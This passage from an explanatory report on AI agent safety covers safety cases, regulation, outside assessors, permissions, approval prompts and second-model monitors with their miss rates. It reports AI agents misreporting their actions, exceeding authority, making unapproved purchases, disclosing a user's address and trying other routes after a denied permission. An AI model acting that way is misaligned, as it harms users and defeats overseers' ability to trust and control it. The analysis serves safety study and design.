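They also found that 152 of the 157 projects offered several routes to similar actions, such as deleting a file through a file tool or a typed command. Of these, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but a control on one route may not cover another. In 123 projects, the researchers found that an action the agent's software checks in one mode might be reachable through a different mode. They say these cases need review but are not confirmed weaknesses.

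The counts cover only what is visible in the published code and don't measure whether it works. A project may contain a test that nobody runs, and another may rely on checks in a hosted service that the researchers couldn't see. Some developers may keep attack tests private to avoid helping attackers. The researchers used AI to help find and summarise material, checked it by hand, and settled disagreements by discussion without measuring how often reviewers agreed. Commercial products such as Muse and Grok Bot were outside the sample, and their makers have far more money for testing. Still, 137 projects had ordinary tests and eight had attack tests, a gap too large for these problems to explain easily.

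Dai and colleagues recommend that developers define each control by what it protects rather than by the route it guards. A rule about payments would then apply to cards, store credit and any method added later. They also want every powerful route to have a test that fails if somebody removes the control. Such a test takes little effort to write, and a developer can run it after every update without needing 30,000 errands.

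## Safety cases, standards and outside review

Before releasing an agent, a developer may have the results of 30,000 test errands, a proof about the payment program and a log of the training run. None of these settles whether to release the agent. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries connect such evidence to the decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

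The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Researchers have applied the idea to the most advanced AI models since about 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

A claim in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the agent never spends more than $200 a day". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test result, and the argument explains why it does. A defeater is a reason to suspect that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim.

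### A safety case for a shopping agent

Suppose an agent orders food and cleaning products for households, and the owners don't review its orders. The developer claims that the agent is acceptably safe for this use, meaning that an owner can lose at most $200 a day and that no more than one order in 10,000 contains an allergen the household has listed.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
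| The agent spends at most $200 a day | A proof about the payment program | Every purchase goes through that program |
| At most one order in 10,000 contains a listed allergen | 30,000 test orders without such a failure | The test orders resemble real ones, and the grader recognises every listed allergen |
| No other danger is serious | A list of dangers drawn up with shops and households | The people who made the list knew how orders go wrong |

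A reviewer points out that shops often replace items that are out of stock, whereas the test's mock shop never ran out of anything. This is a defeater for the second claim because the test results, though correct, don't cover substitutes. Suppose 5% of real orders include a substitute, and 1% of those substitutes bring in a listed allergen. Then five orders in 10,000 would contain an allergen from a substitute, five times the limit. The second claim would fail, and so would the main claim, however good the proof about payments is.

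The developer could have its ordering software refuse all substitutes, but would then need evidence that every shop obeys the refusal. It could also narrow the claim to households without allergies, which would exclude the people a substitute could harm most. The third claim may have a defeater too, for instance if nobody considered that the agent might order two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed.

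### The six stages of AMLAS

The AMLAS guidance, developed at the University of York, shows how to build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. Each of its six stages produces its own evidence and argument.

| Stage | What the developer does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the model must meet | A description of the system, its surroundings and the model's role |
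| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Reasons why a model that meets the targets would be safe enough |
| 3. Data | Sets requirements for the data, then collects and checks them | A log of decisions about the data, and the results of the checks |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | A log of design choices and settings, and the results of internal tests |
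| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data its developers have not seen, or proves properties of it | The results, and a record that the data stayed separate |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the whole system and tests that | Results in realistic situations, and a log of wrong behaviour |

The first stage lets a developer divide a limit between the model and the software around it. Suppose a conventional program compares each product's label with the household's list and blocks nine unsafe orders in ten. If the limit is one unsafe order in 10,000, the model can propose up to one in 1,000. But this calculation holds only if the program blocks the model's unsafe orders as often as it blocks others. If a label leaves out an allergen, both the model and the program will probably miss it.

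Developers often have to return to an earlier stage when they find a fault. If the agent fails verification because it doesn't recognise the Spanish word for peanuts, the developer may need to change the data requirements and then train and verify the model again.

AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from a fixed collection of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own attempts, so a log of collected data can't fully cover its training. Researchers at York have since adapted the method as AMLAS-RL, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding with anything. A shopping agent meets far more varied situations than that vehicle. Its developer would need to show, among other things, that the grader rewards the right orders, that each reward was applied to the right attempt, and that the mock shop behaves like real ones,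 including when it runs out of peanut-free biscuits.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for developers to make this kind of argument in structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) goes ahead. It has three parts, on technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents.

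Many of the technical safeguards deal with faults that had already occurred at OpenAI or its competitors. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, people and AI agents would both review the training data, and developers would adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had mistakenly let its graders see such reasoning. Developers would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. Records of agents' actions would go into storage that nobody could alter.

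According to thezvi's summary of the procedures, the people who may approve a run are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff would write down their objections in a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why. After an incident, the company would look for the cause and publish its findings.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. To become a safety case, a list of good practices would need a claim about how much risk is acceptable and an argument that the practices together keep the risk below that level. Without these, a company could follow every item and still miss a danger that isn't on the list. thezvi similarly doubts that the whole list would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants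 an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because an attempt is evidence about the model, while the outcome depends partly on the safeguard.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers three broader stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Later the model gets wider access, and safety depends more on its own behaviour and on controls in the product. Evidence from one stage therefore can't simply carry over to the next. For example, tests without internet access don't establish how a model would behave with access to a customer's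 mailbox.

The people who make these decisions work for the company that wants to sell the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. According to the November account, the advisory group "may" review the outcome of a stage, which does not commit it to doing so every time.

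### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authority more often. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also pressed on without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

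Both faults would matter in an ordinary household. A shopping agent with the first fault might report that it had cancelled an order when it had not. An agent with the second might open an account at another shop because the usual one was out of coffee. People are unlikely to notice either fault in a short trial, since a false report of success looks just like a true one.

The release gate worked as intended. OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' unease. In 2026 it measured the problem before release and cancelled a flagship product because of the result, despite the expense. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later products.

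Outsiders cannot verify much of this. They cannot rerun the tests on a model that OpenAI has not released, so they have to rely on the company's description of the results. They also cannot tell from the interview whether OpenAI set the pass mark before or after seeing the scores. Rejecting one model does not show how many faulty models pass the same review. Comparing the reviews of released models with the faults users later found would help estimate that number.

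Jain compared the results with those of GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is useful, but it cannot replace a fixed limit. If a developer let each new model deceive users 5% more often than the last, the rate would be 63% higher after ten releases, even though no single increase looked alarming.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review of 2009 the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years. He concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire risk before the crash. Those thirty years covered only the situations that had arisen, as did Shane Mac's quiet weeks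 with his agents.

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms what its writers already believed. Feakins and colleagues fear that safety cases for advanced AI could have the same flaw, mainly because much of the work on them begins after the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem, and argues that it is therefore safe to release. To get an aircraft certified, its makers must show not only that it did not crash during tests but also which design decisions made a crash less likely, and they keep revising the safety case until the aircraft leaves service. For an AI model, such decisions might include changing the training to limit dangerous knowledge, or weighing the risks of a design whose reasoning people cannot read before deciding whether to build it.

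They also find mistakes in how AI researchers construct the arguments. One published example places its evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. Doing the same in the shopping agent's safety case would mean deleting the column in which the reviewer found the fault. Other proposals split the work into separate safety cases, such as one for the first stage of training alone, and could miss problems caused by interactions between stages.

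If AI developers borrow the name without the methods, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs. (Habli is one of the people who developed AMLAS, so he has a stake in the established methods, but the point holds regardless.)

Others reject safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that they have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry is reasonable, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may look less hard for signs that it isn't. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer could produce one compelling case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly, and that doing one properly means collecting evidence about risks throughout development and continuing to test after release.

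This reply is correct about the method, but the Nimrod's safety case was also meant to follow an established method, and even a good method doesn't make people want to find bad news. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thinks moving from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

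A developer can make paper safety less likely by assigning someone to find defeaters and giving them enough time for the work and the authority to delay a release. It can also publish the defeaters it could not answer and check whether its safety cases ever change a decision, as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did. If a hundred reviews in a row find no reason to change anything, either the products are remarkably good or the reviews are a formality.

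OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer Feakins and colleagues, because they start during training and include the data and graders. But they leave out the earlier stages of training, and the later reviews are separate. Some difference from aviation is also unavoidable, because nobody can calculate how one more set of demonstrations will change an agent's behaviour the way an engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar changes the load it will bear. The safety case for an agent therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than the safety case for an aircraft does on tests of the finished aircraft.

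### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this work into a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as machinery and medical devices. Three of the duties closely match the evidence in a safety case:

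| Article | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data | Training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for gaps and biases |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each throughout the system's life, with accuracy stated in the instructions, and protection against errors and attacks such as poisoned data |
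| 17 | Quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, data and risk management, for monitoring and incident reports after release, and for who is responsible |

These duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

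An agent that buys groceries or books restaurants would normally not be high-risk, so these three articles would not apply to it even after those dates. They would apply to the same model if an employer used it in a product that ranks job applicants. The articles require "appropriate" accuracy but give no numbers, so the provider has to work out what is appropriate with the help of technical standards. For most of the listed uses, the provider may also assess its own compliance.

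The Act has other rules for the makers of large general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's practices for models covered by the law, which depends partly on how much computing power was used to train them. OpenAI also keeps its *Preparedness Framework* because its internal practices sometimes go beyond the law and may use a different definition of catastrophic risk.

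ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation that adopts it has to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. It can then ask an outside body for a certificate. The EU's delay does not affect the standard, because adopting it is voluntary. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well its products work. A company could hold one and still sell an agent that orders peanuts for a child with an allergy, if the company had followed its procedures.

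*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) provides a catalogue for developers and auditors of individual AI applications. For each area of risk, the developer analyses what could go wrong, sets criteria, describes the measures taken and judges whether they meet the criteria. The measures cover the data, the model, the surrounding software and its operation. Under reliability, one of six dimensions, the catalogue separately covers normal conditions, disturbances, catching errors and estimating uncertainty. The original German version dates from 2021, before today's kind of AI agent existed.

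The companies are also working on common standards for the most capable models. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to pursue them with or without government support, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They leave open who would enforce this requirement.

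The proposed limits would start from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and combine it with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code. A company could therefore be the only one able to tell when it had reached a limit.

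### The outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Depending on the work, the assessors can see source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, and talk to the staff responsible.

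| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests of the models' behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
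| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's part is structured like a small safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' aims, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts means very little if the monitoring could not have detected one.

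Apollo has some protection against pressure. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. A reader might therefore learn that evidence is missing but not what it would have shown.

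The arrangement gives less access than Altman promised on 12 September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators employee-level access. According to thezvi, the assessors stay only for short periods, cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour. Three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed think the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching assessors negotiate for slightly better access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three researchers may hold a grudge, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know what such work requires.

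The four organisations have relevant expertise and, apart from Goodfire, mainly look for problems on the public's behalf. Goodfire's work resembles a service to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying the company for over $5 billion before Goodfire declined. The bigger limitation is that OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment, and none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Even an excellent study of one training run would not reveal that managers had skipped a review of another.

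### The Agent Reliability Profile

A customer still can't tell from an assessment of a company's training methods whether a particular agent is fit for a particular job. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, argue that agents in fields such as power supply and robotics need graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal for banking in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft for comment. They want each agent in use to carry a document with a claim that tests can disprove. Hsu, a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks, now works with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

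The claim is that the agent functions reliably within a stated boundary. For an agent D, Hsu and colleagues write the boundary as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

T is the level of autonomy, O the setting in which the agent works, A⁺ and A⁻ the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C the controls that contain it. They designed the scheme for finance and think that experts could adapt it to other fields. A version for the shopping agent might look like this:

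| Part of the boundary | Example | What would disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Orders without approval up to $50 and asks above that | Logs show that the owner approves larger orders without reading them |
| Setting | Food and cleaning products from three named shops | The agent keeps ordering after it leaves those shops' sites |
| Actions | May search, order and cancel, but not open accounts | Its login allows it to open accounts |
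| Controls | A $200 daily limit and no substitutes | The limit appears in the manual but not in the running software |

Besides the boundary, a profile records the evidence and its source, the minimum standards the agent met, how long the claim is valid, and who issued it. Failing a safety minimum blocks the profile even if average performance is high, so many good orders can't make up for dangerous ones. Assurance has three levels. At the first, the organisation that uses the agent compiles its own documents. At the second, it tests the agent in the setting where it will work. At the third, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. A first-level profile is therefore only a well-organised assertion, and a buyer who sees the name without the level could easily be misled.

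A new model, an extra tool, wider login rights or a weaker control can void or narrow a profile. This is sensible but could be hard to apply to household products, because each profile covers one agent in one set-up. A maker with ten million users has about ten million set-ups, and many of them change whenever somebody connects a new account.

Hsu and colleagues found a similar problem at banks, where staff create their own agents on a shared platform. They propose a separate profile for the platform, with limits that no agent on it can exceed. If one agent breaks a limit, this disproves the platform's claim and voids the profile of every other agent that relies on that claim. A maker of household agents could similarly guarantee that no agent on its service can exceed a spending limit or open an account. Such a profile covers only containment, so an owner would still need other evidence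 that the agent buys the right products.

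## Stopping a wrong action before it takes effect

A maker may promise that its agent never spends money without approval, but the promise holds only if software between the model's decision and the payment enforces it. In October 2026, Mint reported on Annica Benning, who had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, made by the startup Instinct, to show her some alternatives from the same site. The agent chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve it, but she says the order went through without her approval and she couldn't cancel it. The agent had paid with store credit, which she says bypassed the approval step for cards.

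The article includes no response from Instinct, so the explanation is Benning's alone. If she is right, the check covered only one way of paying. It should have covered store credit too, because spending $60 of credit leaves her with $60 less to spend, just as a card payment does.

Other checks could have stopped the same order. The agent could have had no access to the credit, or a fixed rule could have blocked the order. The model could have been unsure enough to ask, or a second model could have noticed that Benning had only asked to see alternatives. The owner's approval comes after all of these, followed by a delay or a refund if that fails too.

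### What the agent can reach

Permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of its model's output. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to give agents read-only access and to let them pay only from a separate account with a limited balance, which caps how much they can lose from it. The separate account would not have helped with the bikini, because store credit sits in the customer's account at the shop. An agent that can log in there may be able to spend the credit without using a bank account.

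Permissions also tend to accumulate. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says that people grant permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to revoke them. Nearly 40% of Instinct's users link a credit card within three weeks, according to its founder, quoted in Inc. Russia. A permission that expires when the task ends would be safer than one that someone must remember to revoke.

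Within those permissions, fixed rules sort the agent's requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common sequence in which the software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a harmless list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can reverse it. A shopping agent might be forbidden to open a credit account, free to search and fill a basket, and required to ask before it places an order.

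### Rules about effects

Dai and colleagues advise defining a control by what it protects. The rule "ask before charging a card" would then become "ask before placing any order that uses up something of value". If every way of paying goes through the step that submits the order, that step is the simplest place to enforce the broader rule.

A rule about effects works only if software can predict what an action will do, which is harder than recognising a card payment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model read tool descriptions and sort the tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model agreed with human labellers about the main consequence 90% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools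 they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the needless blocks to 7%. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

A payment company can also check an agent's purchases. American Express has announced a system that records the seller, price and kind of product a customer has agreed to, and compares each order with that record before paying. In an example reported by Inc. Russia, a customer wants white Nike shoes in size 9, the agent picks Adidas, and the company stops the payment. The system checks much more than the price, but only for payments that go through American Express.

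A spending limit doesn't cover every choice an agent makes either. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of someone who asks for a holiday under $3,000. That person has approved a budget, but the agent may then choose a non-refundable fare and add insurance.

Some harmful effects involve no payment. Matt J. Robb had Meta's agent, Muse, handle the listing for a keyboard he was selling. By his account, it agreed to a sale he had not approved, gave the buyer his location and arranged an evening pickup, and the buyer came to his building. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. The screenshots don't show why it didn't ask here. The software may have treated the pickup as part of a conversation Robb had already authorised. A rule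 about revealing where the owner lives would apply in any conversation, including an authorised one.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that asked about everything would save its owner very little work. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of interrupting the owner. With a 2% chance of error, a $200 loss and an interruption that costs $1 of the owner's time, the expected loss is $4, so the agent should ask. At a 0.3% chance of error the expected loss is 60 cents, and it should go ahead. The break-even point is c/L, here 0.5%.

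This reasoning predates today's agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an email how likely its reader was to want an appointment. Based on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, the program did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking.

A shopping agent has the same three options. Suppose a correct purchase is worth $10 to the owner, so failing to make it costs $10. The other figures stay as above. The table gives the expected cost of each option.

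| Chance the purchase is right | Buy | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $190.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $20.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 98% | $4.00 | $1.00 | $9.80 |
| 99.8% | $0.40 | $1.00 | $9.98 |

Asking is cheapest over a wide range, from 10% to 99.5%, partly because the table assumes that the owner always answers correctly. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss like a large chance of a small one. An owner who couldn't cope with losing $5,000 might want to be asked even when asking costs more on average.

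### When the agent is too sure

The rule fails if the agent underestimates p. Suppose an agent reports 99.8% confidence in purchases that are right only 98% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 40 cents and buys without asking. Over 1,000 such purchases it will make about 20 mistakes and lose $4,000, whereas asking every time would have cost $1,000.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found much bigger gaps. They had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same model review each result and estimate the chance it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, which succeeded on 35% of the tasks. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. These are older models and the tasks were hard, so the gap may be far smaller for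 shopping. But in the example above, less than two percentage points of overconfidence led to the wrong decision.

Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the work was correct, made its confidence estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad work. A developer can make that kind of correction more accurately by comparing past estimates with results and rescaling them. But an equal drop doesn't help with choosing which actions to ask about, because that requires lower confidence in wrong actions than in right ones. The Gemini and Claude models' estimates fell more for bad work, which would help, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

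*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent should estimate its confidence that the whole task will succeed, rather than that each action is correct, since several different actions may be acceptable at any one step. For example, an agent could be almost certain that it has pressed the right button and still be buying a swimsuit the user doesn't want.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

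Abstention means that an agent declines to act when its confidence is too low and leaves the decision to its owner. Suppose an agent would make 1,000 purchases, 20 of them wrong, and the developer has it abstain on the 100 it is least sure of. If those 100 include 15 of the errors, the other 900 contain only 5, and the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.6%. If the confidence scores are no better than random, the owner still has to review 100 purchases, but they will include only about 2 errors, and the error rate on the rest will stay at about 2%.

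Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold. It produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Suppose the developer has kept 999 past requests out of training and knows which product the owner wanted in each. For each request, the model gives every candidate product a probability. The developer calculates a score for the request by subtracting the right product's probability from 1, so a high score means the model did badly. The developer then sorts the 999 scores.

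For a 95% rate, the cutoff is the 950th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, then for each new request the agent keeps every product with a probability of at least 30%. It buys the product if exactly one remains, and asks if several or none remain.

The method works because the new request's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the old ones. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the list includes the right product. This holds even if the model is overconfident. A model that often gives the right product a tiny probability gets a looser cutoff and longer lists, so the owner gets more questions.

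The guarantee has conditions that are easy to miss:

- The old and new requests must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Christmas shopping or a redesigned website can break this.
- The right product must be among the candidates. If the agent never found it, no cutoff will help.
- The 95% is an average over all requests. The rate could be 99% for groceries and 60% for swimwear.

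The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the purchases the agent makes without asking, which matter most here. In 1,000 requests, about 50 sets will leave out the right product. If 600 sets contain a single product, so the agent buys without asking, and all 50 misses are among them, more than 8% of those purchases will be wrong. The developer should therefore measure the error rate of those purchases directly. A 95% target is also too low for the $200 purchase, where the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure. A stricter target means larger sets and more questions.

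### A second reviewer and its false alarms

A second model can check each proposed action before it takes effect, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But when harmful actions are rare, most of its alarms will be false even if it is quite accurate.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions. An owner who checks all 1,094 alarms will find that only 95 of them, or about 9%, are real.

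Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught every harmful action, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a monitor in use on the company's programming agent. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which examined only the flagged actions, reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4%. However, the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, about 17% of the actions flagged by the full system would be harmful, compared with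 1% of those flagged by the first stage.

The monitor judges an action by what it would do, not by how the command is worded. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Benning's case also depends on consent, because asking to see alternatives is related to buying one but doesn't authorise the purchase.

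A false alarm in this system need not interrupt the user, because the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. The software asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Looking for alternatives needs care with purchases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to proceed when someone denies a permission, which can feel like overreach if the person objected to the action itself. An agent that can't charge a card might try store credit next, so a refusal should apply to the purchase as well as the payment method.

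A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether an attempt would succeed before the work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### How people answer approval prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

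In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do programming work, and one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than somebody spending their own money. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the monitor. Still, the low refusal rate fits the earlier evidence that people check less when they rarely see an error.

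The prompts that ask users to approve an agent's actions are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

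*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what a prompt should contain. Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt to judge 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. In some cases the problem lay in an earlier step. For example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file that actually contains every invoice.

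| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

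Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the effect seemed to help further, but after adjustment the difference from the log could still be due to chance. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short one, so the better prompts are suitable for a few important decisions but would be tiresome if used for every decision.

If the owner catches only a share d of the errors, a question is therefore worth its cost when p × L × d > c. For the $200 purchase, p × L is $4. A prompt that catches 45% of errors, as the short description did, is worth $1.80 and justifies a $1 interruption. At the programming experiment's rate of 13.6%, it is worth 54 cents, and at 5% it is worth 20 cents, so neither would justify the interruption. These rates come from different tasks, so the amounts are only illustrative. Besides wasting time, needless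 prompts reduce the value of important ones if they make people less likely to catch the errors in them.

### Fewer prompts, better placed

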